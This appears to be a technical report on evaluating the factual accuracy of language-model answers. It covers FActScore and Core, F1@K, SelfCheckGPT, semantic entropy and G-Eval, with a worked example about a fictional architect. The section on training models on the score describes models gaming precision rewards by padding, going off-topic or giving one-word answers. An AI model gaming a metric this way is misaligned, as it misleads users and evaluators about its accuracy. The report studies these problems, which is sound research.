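Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever either of facts *i* and *j* entails the other.

The constraint removes repetition. If an answer includes both "Ellison was an architect" and "Ellison worked as an architect", Core can select only one. Another constraint limits the number of selected facts that the original sentence doesn't support.

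The weights deal with trivia. The evaluator, or a language model, lists statements that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "Ellison is a person" and "Ellison is famous". The weight of a fact *c* is then

*w*(*c*) = the smallest value of −log *P*(*c* | *h*) over all the statements *h* on the list.

"Ellison exists" is nearly certain once you know she is a person, so its weight is close to zero. "Ellison designed the Harbour Library" is very unlikely to be true of a random person, so it gets a high weight. In the experiments, Core also excluded any fact that followed from the list.

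In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but this never happened when Core was used.

These results are convincing evidence that Core penalises padding, but they don't establish that its scores are accurate, because Jiang and colleagues had no human scores to compare them with. Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. When Jiang and colleagues combined it with SAFE, the score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. Core uses the weights only to choose which facts to check, so a serious mistake among those facts lowers the score no more than a minor one.

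### Recall and the choice of *K*

Leaving things out is an even easier way to raise precision. If the Ellison answer ended after its first sentence, all four remaining facts would be supported and its score would rise from 62.5 to 100 per cent, but it would no longer mention the building she designed.

Min and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on LLAMA, had very similar FActScores at the same size. But the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna wrote about 51 facts per biography, compared with about 17 for the Alpaca of that size. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score.

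SAFE combines precision and length in a measure called F1@*K*, which Wei and colleagues introduced together with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. VeriScore uses the same measure. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the total number. Then

*P* = *S* / *T*

*R*ₖ = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2*PR*ₖ / (*P* + *R*ₖ), or 0 if *S* = 0.

*K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models produced for each kind of prompt, such as 32 for LongFact and 11 for ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

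The choice of *K* can decide which answer wins. Here are the one-sentence and three-sentence Ellison answers:

| Answer | *S* | *T* | F1@8 | F1@12 | F1@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All three sentences | 5 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

If *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to

F1@*K* = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*).

Setting 8/(4 + *K*) equal to 10/(8 + *K*) gives *K* = 12. The short answer scores higher when *K* is below 12, and the long one scores higher when *K* is above 12, even though its extra sentences add one true fact and three claims that the page doesn't support.

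The simpler formula also shows when guessing raises the score. Each new claim adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is supported. On average, this raises the score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@*K*. A model with a score of 0.6 therefore gains by adding claims that are supported only 31 per cent of the time, until it reaches *K* supported claims. After that, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

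Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@*K* favours longer answers. A newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 on VeriScore, compared with 56.0 for an earlier version, which they attribute to the newer one writing about 9 sentences per answer instead of 16. Penalising shorter answers is reasonable if the question calls for detail, but not if a short answer is enough.

Because *K* depends on the models in the comparison, a model's score can change when another model is added or removed. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets *K* to the median number of *supported* claims, which will usually be lower than Song and colleagues' median of all claims. Two papers can therefore report different VeriScores for the same answers. I would report precision and the number of supported claims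 separately, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

Neither number fully measures factual recall, because neither accounts for which facts are missing. Min and colleagues cite an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. Detecting that gap requires a list of what the biography should contain.

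### Training models on the score

The weaknesses of precision matter more when developers use it to train a model, because training will push the model to exploit them. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways, calculated precision from VeriScore's claims, and tested the resulting models on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate below 50 per cent means GPT-4o usually chose the original model's answers.

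| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then learning to prefer precise answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
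| Reinforcement learning, rewarding precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitating precise answers made the model less informative, with about a quarter fewer supported claims. Chen and colleagues' next method learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They used only pairs of similar length, because more precise answers tend to be shorter and the model could otherwise have learned simply to write less. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also limited the difference in length, to 10 per cent.

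Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and receives a reward for each, had a different side effect. When only precision was rewarded, the model drifted off the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes mostly listed facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can also lead to much shorter answers, but in this comparison the number of supported claims went up. This may be because their reward, *S*/(*T* + 1), slightly favours long answers. It gives 0.5 to an answer with one supported claim and 0.98 to an answer with fifty. Rewarding detail as well as precision raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the answers became more general and the win rate fell to 36.9 per cent. Only the version that rewarded precision and relevance, but not detail, both improved precision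 and clearly beat the original model on win rate.

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains from this method, but they used only a tenth of the published training steps, so their result is weak evidence against it. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of the biographies from their version. The range for models that wrote long answers was 36 to 46 per cent, so the reward is probably not the main cause of the irrelevant claims. But the reward did give higher scores to answers that contained more of them, so longer training could make the problem worse.

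A model trained with FAITH, a method that uses short answers to factual questions, often replied with a single word when asked for a biography. It averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the model without this training, yet it had the highest precision of any model in the comparison, at 37.4 per cent. With *K* set to 20, its recall was 1.9 per cent and its F1@*K* was the lowest.

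When FAITH's model answered more general requests, its average precision depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated answers with no claims to check. Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero, which made the average 10.1 per cent. Leaving those answers out raised the average to 78.1 per cent.

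## SelfCheckGPT and agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT compares a model's answer with other answers the same model gives to the same prompt. Unlike FActScore, it doesn't need a source that covers the subject. Its premise is that the answers will agree on facts the model has learned well and differ where the model is making things up.

Manakul and colleagues explain the premise with two unfinished sentences, "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". A model's training data probably mentions Messi many times, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability. For John Smith, many professions are about equally probable, and a model that answers repeatedly will probably name several of them. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can look for uncertain words directly, but SelfCheckGPT is meant for models that return only text.

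### From repeated answers to a score

The model first writes a main answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model uses its most probable wording. It then answers the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1, where less probable words can also appear. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 samples for each main answer.

In the variant that worked best, a judge model reads one sample and one sentence of the main answer, and decides whether the sample supports the sentence. The score of sentence *i* is

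*S*(*i*) = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *N*,

where the sum runs over all *N* samples. Each *x* is 0 if the judge replies "Yes", 1 if it replies "No" and 0.5 if it replies anything else. The score of the whole passage is the average of its sentence scores.

Suppose the model that wrote about Ellison answers five more times. Every sample gets her nationality, profession and birth right and credits her with the Harbour Library. Only two details vary:

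| Sample | Library opened | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972 | Northern Medal, 1980 |
| 2 | 1972 | None mentioned |
| 3 | 1972 | Dominion Prize, 1978 |
| 4 | 1968 | None mentioned |
| 5 | 1972 | Civic Arts Award, 1983 |

A judge that makes no mistakes then gives these scores:

| Sentence in the main answer | Samples that don't support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellison was a Canadian architect born in Leeds in 1931. | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |
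| She designed the Harbour Library, which opened in 1972. | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| She won the Northern Medal in 1980. | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |

The passage scores 0.33. The invented medal scores high, as the premise predicts, but the wrong date scores nearly as low as the true sentence because only one sample has the right year. Drawing more samples would not help, because if the model writes 1972 four times out of five, the date's score will settle near 0.2.

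### The other four variants

A cheaper variant replaces the judge model with a smaller program trained for natural language inference. The sample is the premise, and the program produces a raw number for each possible relation between the sample and the sentence. If *z*ₑ is the number for entailment and *z*꜀ the number for contradiction, then

*P*(contradiction) = exp(*z*꜀) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀)),

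and the sentence's score is the average of this value over the samples.

The formula leaves out the neutral class, which matters when a sample doesn't mention the detail. Sample 2 doesn't mention prizes, so the judge model in the prompt variant should answer "No", which adds a full point of doubt. An inference program might instead give probabilities of 0.94 for neutral, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.02 for entailment. The formula turns these into 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. Swapping the two small probabilities would give 0.33. The score for an omitted detail can therefore depend on a small difference between two low probabilities.

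The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about a sentence, such as "When did the library open?" A second program answers each question once using the main answer and once using each sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer.

BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing a language model's numerical representations of their words. This variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1. It probably misses many wrong dates, since two sentences that differ only in the year are very similar.

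The n-gram variant counts how often each word, or short run of words, occurs in the samples and the main answer together, and gives a high score to a sentence that contains a rare one. The best version uses only the rarest single word, so "Northern" would give the sentence about the medal a high score. Unlike the other four variants, the n-gram variant has no upper limit on its scores.

### The test on GPT-3 biographies

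Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. To avoid very obscure subjects, they chose from the longest fifth of the articles in an existing collection. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, rating 516 accurate, 631 slightly inaccurate and 761 badly inaccurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and where they disagreed, the study used the worse label. Their agreement, as given earlier, was a kappa of 0.595 for three classes and 0.748 for two.

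The main result is an area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). The calculation ranks all the sentences from most to least doubtful, flags only the top one, and then lowers the cutoff one sentence at a time. Each step gives a precision (the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate) and a recall (the share of inaccurate sentences flagged so far). Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and on the scale that Manakul and colleagues use, the area under it is 100 for a perfect ranking.

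A random ranking would score about 72.96, because its precision at any cutoff stays close to the share of inaccurate sentences in the data, which is 1,392 of 1,908, or 72.96 per cent. The prompt variant's 93.42 therefore covers about three quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score. That is a good result, but readers would overrate it if they assumed that a random ranking scored 0.

The chance level changes with the task, as the table shows. The second column covers only badly inaccurate sentences and leaves out the 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely.

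| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding badly inaccurate sentences in partly true passages | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores for passages (Pearson × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities, averaged | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
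| Rarest single word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| Natural language inference | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

In the second column, the prompt variant's score is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. This task is harder and more useful, because a reader may notice that a passage describes the wrong person entirely but is less likely to notice one false sentence among true ones. The natural language inference variant nearly matches the prompt variant on the easier task but falls further behind on this one.

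AUC-PR also doesn't show where to put the cutoff. In the Ellison example, both inaccurate sentences rank above the accurate one, so the AUC-PR is a perfect 100, but an evaluator who flags everything above 0.5 would still miss the wrong date. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, found that a cutoff of 0.75 gave the prompt variant its best F1 on the GPT-3 passages. They needed the human labels to find it, and someone checking a new model's answers has no such labels.

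SelfCheckGPT ranks whole passages from most to least accurate fairly well, with a correlation of 78.32 and a rank correlation of 78.30. Some of this performance probably comes from the entirely invented passages, which should be the easiest to separate from the rest.

With ChatGPT as the judge, using four samples instead of 20 lowered the prompt variant's correlation only from 78.32 to 76.47. When GPT-3 judged its own text with four samples, the correlation was 73.11, so a model can check itself reasonably well. Weaker models of the time, including LLaMA, could not do the judging.

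The test covers one model and mostly one kind of text. Sawczyn and colleagues repeated it with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and got almost the same AUC-PR on the GPT-3 passages, 93.60. They also built a second dataset from answers to more varied questions, and there the same method scored 46.91 against a chance level of 21.70. On the GPT-3 passages, the method had covered about three quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Doing so again would have given a score just over 80, but it covered only about a third of the distance. The lower chance level therefore explains only about a quarter of the drop from 93.60.

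### True statements that vary

SelfCheckGPT can wrongly flag a true statement when the model can produce the fact but doesn't include it in every answer. If only one sample in five mentioned that Ellison was born in Leeds, a separate sentence in the main answer giving her birthplace would score 0.8, the same as the invented medal. Biographies are prone to this because a writer has to choose from many true details.

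A different kind of false alarm occurs when the main answer is right and the samples are wrong. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Its main answer, generated at temperature 0, was correct, but the extra randomness of a higher temperature introduced errors in several samples.

Semantic entropy deals with variation in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and group those that entail each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, then

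semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*).

When the model's word probabilities are unavailable, *P*(*c*) is the share of the samples in the group. If four of five answers give 1972 as the year the library opened and the fifth gives 1968, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). It would be 1.61 if all five years were different and 0 if they were all the same.

Farquhar and colleagues report AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Unlike AUC-PR, it has the same chance level, 0.5, whatever the share of wrong answers. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every change of wording as a change of answer.

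Grouping answers by meaning requires deciding which differences matter. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups, so it wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues also had to account for the model's choice of details, since it might write about a person's family in one sample and profession in the next. Their program therefore splits the biography into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then asks the model those questions and measures the entropy of the replies. A model that had left Leeds out of four samples could still answer "Leeds" every time the program asked where Ellison was born. This removes the false alarm but requires many more calls to the model.

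### Checking facts instead of sentences

The score of 0.2 for the second Ellison sentence doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. FactSelfCheck, the method that Sawczyn and colleagues introduced, solves this by scoring each fact separately. It writes facts as triples, such as (Harbour Library, opened in, 1972). One version counts how often the same triple appears in the samples:

*H*(*f*) = 1 − (number of samples that contain fact *f*) / (number of samples).

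The version that did best on the GPT-3 passages uses a judge model to check whether each sample supports the fact, even if the wording differs. For Ellison, it would give 0.0 to her design of the library and 0.2 to the date. An editor would then know to check the date, but only if they considered 0.2 high enough to investigate.

On the 5,488 facts in the GPT-3 passages, this version had an AUC-PR of 93.41. SelfCheckGPT got 86.18 when each fact was given the average score of the sentences that contained it, and random scores got 65.79. GPT-4o labelled the facts by comparing them with Wikipedia biographies, so these figures depend on that model's labels. When Sawczyn and colleagues combined the fact scores into sentence scores and used the human labels, FactSelfCheck got 92.45, slightly below SelfCheckGPT's 93.60. FactSelfCheck therefore helps locate errors within sentences but doesn't find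 more of the sentences that contain them.

Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether the extra detail helps with corrections. GPT-4o rewrote the passages from its own knowledge, and a judge model compared the results with Wikipedia. Without a list of suspected errors, 23 per cent of the rewritten sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25 per cent, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31 per cent. They describe the larger gain as a 35.5 per cent increase, which is correct in relative terms, but 64 per cent of the sentences were still wrong.

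Correct answers that include different details can still appear to disagree after they are split into claims. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a method that draws five answers, splits each into claims and, for every pair of answers, divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims in the two combined. The doubt score is 1 minus the average overlap. If one answer correctly gives only Ellison's birthplace, another only her birth year and a third only her library, they share no claims and would get a score of 1, the highest possible, although all three are true.

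### Errors that every sample repeats

False alarms waste an editor's time, but consistent errors are more serious because the method presents them as reliable. Popular misconceptions of the kind TruthfulQA collects are an obvious place to look for them. *HaloScope* (2024) tested SelfCheckGPT on answers by two older models:

| Question set | Llama 2 7B, AUROC | OPT 6.7B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.50 |
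| TriviaQA, general trivia | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TyDiQA-GP, reading comprehension | 0.49 | 0.75 |

SelfCheckGPT was useful on trivia but close to chance on TruthfulQA. That pattern would be expected if the models repeated the same myths in every sample, but two details weaken it as evidence for that explanation. SelfCheckGPT also failed on Llama's reading-comprehension answers, where misconceptions are an unlikely cause. And the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which makes them more alike than samples drawn at 1, the temperature Manakul and colleagues used.

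Tan and colleagues tested this more directly by separating the errors that a model repeated in all fifteen extra answers from its other errors. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Semantic entropy is by definition lowest when every sample means the same thing, so a repeated error looks at least as trustworthy as any correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and explicitly exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data.

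Changing the question can expose some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether 3691 is a prime number, and it repeatedly replied that it is not. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly replied that they are. They call this a question-level hallucination, because the error is tied to one way of asking. (The wrong answers also disagreed on the factors, giving 7 and 13 in one reply and 7 and 19 in another, so a comparison of individual facts might have caught the mistake without a new question.)

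The SAC3 method has a model reword the question ten times and measures how often the answers to the rewordings conflict with the original answer. On 500 questions about prime numbers, checking repeated answers to the original wording had an AUROC of 0.659, and checking across rewordings had an AUROC of 0.994. On the questions about senators, the figures were 0.561 and 0.997.

Those two tests overstate how well the method works, because the right answer was always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. The near-perfect scores mainly mean that ChatGPT tended to get the reworded questions right. On two sets of ordinary questions with answers written by ChatGPT, rewording raised the AUROC less, from 0.742 to 0.813 on one and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other. It may help even less with popular misconceptions, since the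 models that Lin and colleagues tested did about as badly on paraphrases of TruthfulQA's questions as on the originals.

SAC3 can also put the questions to a second model, to catch errors that one model makes and another does not, which Zhang and colleagues call model-level hallucinations. With the open model Guanaco 33B as the second model, the AUROC rose further on the first set of ordinary questions, from 0.813 to 0.880, but fell on the other set, from 0.772 to 0.727. A second model is useful only if it can answer questions on the subject. On the senator questions, both second models that Zhang and colleagues tried often declined to answer, and the check with Falcon 7B caught only 21 per cent of the wrong answers.

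Checking one model's answers against another's works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6 per cent of the questions to which Qwen consistently gave a wrong answer. But in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports an exploratory comparison on hard science questions in which smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement within one, but the models' errors are not independent.

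### Whether newer models repeat their errors more

Repeated errors persist as models grow, as Tan and colleagues found. Ding's study of the GPT-4.1 family gives a sense of how large the problem can be. It used 50 answers per question to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer correct | 52% | 48% |
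| Cases where at least 80% of the answers agreed | 62% | 77% |
| Share of those cases in which the agreed answer was wrong | 36% | 48% |

The larger model's repeated answers matched more often than the smaller model's but were not correct more often. Even when four fifths of its samples matched, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with correctness was positive for every model and question set, but the correlation never exceeded 0.59 and was only 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on these questions.

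The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. When Ding reran 48 of the questions with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. The four-option format probably makes the problem look worse than it would be for free text, because samples can easily match with so few choices. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a bias toward an option's position.

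Training a model to follow instructions may be part of the cause. Ding suggests that this training can concentrate a model's answers on one option without making that option more likely to be right, but did not test this. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives an example consistent with this suggestion. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version gave the same wrong answer to a medical question, but when the order of the options changed, only the base model's answer varied.

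Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this by using two Qwen3 models that can work with reasoning switched on or off. Everything else about the model stays the same. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical:

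*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer *a*. If a model gave four wrong dates for the Harbour Library, three of them 1972 and one 1975, *C* would be (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

*C* was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of maths and multiple-choice problems. The median increase was 0.133. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the wrong answers with reasoning on came from fewer and perhaps harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and *C* rose in all nine.

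With the reasoning models, a user of SelfCheckGPT would face fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to detect from disagreement. The share of problems on which most of the models' answers were wrong fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent with reasoning. At the smaller model size, the AUROC of agreement as a sign of correctness was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it on one set of maths problems, and 0.869 and 0.805 on the other four sets. These differences are small and inconsistent across individual sets. In Ding's study, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning seemed to make agreement a better guide to correctness. With it, the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement cases on the science questions fell from 39 to 28 per cent. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38, although that increase could be due to chance.

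Consistency can also mean giving compatible answers to related questions, and this kind can accompany error too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how uniformly models apply a concept across different prompts. More consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes in medical tests, even after accounting for their scores on medical benchmarks. This relationship held between models but not within one, so a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict where it would make mistakes.

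None of these studies repeats the original test on long biographies. A newer model could invent fewer medals but still give the same wrong year for the library every time. SelfCheckGPT would then rate its answer as more reliable than the answer that contained both errors but whose date varied between samples.

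## G-Eval and rated text quality

The user chooses the criterion that G-Eval scores, so the metric has no built-in standard of factuality. A high score is evidence of factual accuracy only if the criterion concerns accuracy and the judge model has something to check the text's claims against.

### From a criterion to a score

The method starts with a prompt that describes the task and defines the criterion. To rate coherence, for example, Liu and colleagues told the judge model that a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not just be "a heap of related information".

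They then added the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model wrote three steps: read the article and find its main points, compare the summary with the article, and assign a score from 1 to 5. These steps become part of the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call them an automatic chain of thought, although the model writes them before it sees any of the texts it will rate.

Finally, the judge model fills in a form with a rating and nothing else. Liu and colleagues noticed that one rating, such as 3, often dominates, and that models give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. They therefore weight each possible rating *s* by its probability *p*(*s*):

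score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*.

Suppose the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20. Then

score = 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.73.

If another text had a probability of 0.35 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 5, with the rest unchanged, it would score 3.53. Without the weighting, both texts would score 4, their most probable rating.

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues drew 20 ratings at temperature 1 and used the share of each rating as its probability. This is the same as averaging the 20 ratings, and it adds noise. In the first example, the average has a standard error of about 0.21, which is as large as the gap between the two texts.

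### Which criteria concern facts

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three collections of human ratings. SummEval and QAGS contain news summaries, and Topical-Chat contains replies in conversations where the speaker has an interesting fact to use. Only two of the criteria have anything to do with facts:

| Criterion | Collection | What the judge model rates | Bearing on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
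| Coherence | SummEval, Topical-Chat | Whether the parts of the text connect logically | None |
| Fluency | SummEval | Whether individual sentences are well formed | None |
| Relevance | SummEval | Whether the summary keeps the important content | None |
| Naturalness | Topical-Chat | Whether the reply sounds natural | None |
| Engagingness | Topical-Chat | Whether the reply is dull or interesting | None |
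| Consistency | SummEval, QAGS | Whether the article supports the summary | Faithfulness |
| Groundedness | Topical-Chat | Whether the reply rests on the supplied fact | Faithfulness |

The consistency prompt, which *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reprints, defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails. A true statement that the source does not entail would therefore count against the summary. No criterion in the table measures whether statements are true regardless of the source.

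Some criteria can reward made-up facts. The engagingness prompt gives the top rating to a reply that "presents an interesting fact", so a made-up medal might raise the score. Fluency ratings don't measure factual accuracy. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) explicitly instructs the judge model in its own fluency prompt to ignore factual accuracy, because a false sentence can still read smoothly.

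The criteria can also overlap. The steps that the model wrote for coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which belongs to relevance. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar overlap inside two judge models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. For each criterion, they picked out internal features that were active more often on good summaries than on bad ones, or the reverse. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the data, the features for a single criterion overlapped by 86 per cent in Gemma and 83 per cent in Qwen. The features for two different criteria overlapped by 62 per cent in Gemma and 40 per cent in Qwen, so the models distinguish the criteria, but not completely.

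### Rating the Ellison answer with and without the page

Suppose a user gives the judge model the reference page and asks it to rate the Ellison answer for consistency. The model can detect that 1972 conflicts with 1968 and that nothing on the page supports the medal. Both problems should lower the rating, but the user could not tell from a score of, say, 2.6 where they are or how many there are.

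Without the page, the model receives a tidy biography with exact dates and no internal contradictions. It can compare the biography only with what it learned in training, which may include nothing about an obscure architect.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the source matters by giving the same judge models the same texts with and without it. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, for which chance is 0.5. On a large collection of claims with human labels, three judge models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but no model without the source scored close to any model with it.

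One of their examples shows how good writing can hide an error. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious. A judge model given only the reply found no errors in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a price per square foot.

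A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than a judge given neither the article nor a reference (0.552 against 0.565). A good summary leaves out most of the article, so it can't be used to check other details that a different summary might include. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which judge models tended to give wrong answers too much credit when they had no reference answer.

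A judge model may not follow a reference even when it has one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judge models to mark by the reference. The models often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge model that had learned a wrong date for a famous building might therefore accept that date even if the reference page gave the right one. However, the experiment covered only question answering, and some of its false references were implausible.

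### Agreement with human ratings

SummEval has 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about 100 news articles. For each article, Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval's ranking of the 16 summaries with the human ranking, then averaged the 100 Spearman correlations. The results therefore measure how well G-Eval distinguishes between summaries of the same article. UniEval, in the first row, is a smaller evaluator that was the strongest of the earlier methods.

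| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4, no evaluation steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, no probability weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
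| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

G-Eval's reported average correlation is 0.514, but the four correlations listed beside it average 0.536. In Liu and colleagues' preprint, the fluency correlation was 0.455, which would give an average of 0.523. The published version raised the fluency figure but did not change the reported average.

The mistake spread to later comparisons. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) reports a 2.9 per cent improvement over G-Eval, from 0.514 to 0.529, but the G-Eval correlations it reprints average 0.523, so the improvement is closer to 1 per cent. Figures in other papers may also use different kinds of correlation.

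Recalculating the averages doesn't change the main pattern. Removing either the evaluation steps or the weighting lowers the average by about 0.016, whereas replacing the whole prompt with a bare request for a score lowers it by about 0.07. Most of the benefit over a bare request therefore comes from explaining the task and the criterion.

The benefit of the weighting also depends on the measure of agreement. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, compares the number of text pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. By this measure, GPT-4 did better without the weighting on all four criteria. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties that whole-number ratings produce, since tied pairs count as neither the same order nor opposite orders.

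QAGS is the most relevant of the three collections to this report because it tests only factual consistency. G-Eval with GPT-4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.685 on summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.537 on summaries from XSum, which stray further from the article's wording. The average was 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval. With GPT-3.5 as the judge model, the average was only 0.461, so checking facts against an article evidently requires a capable judge model.

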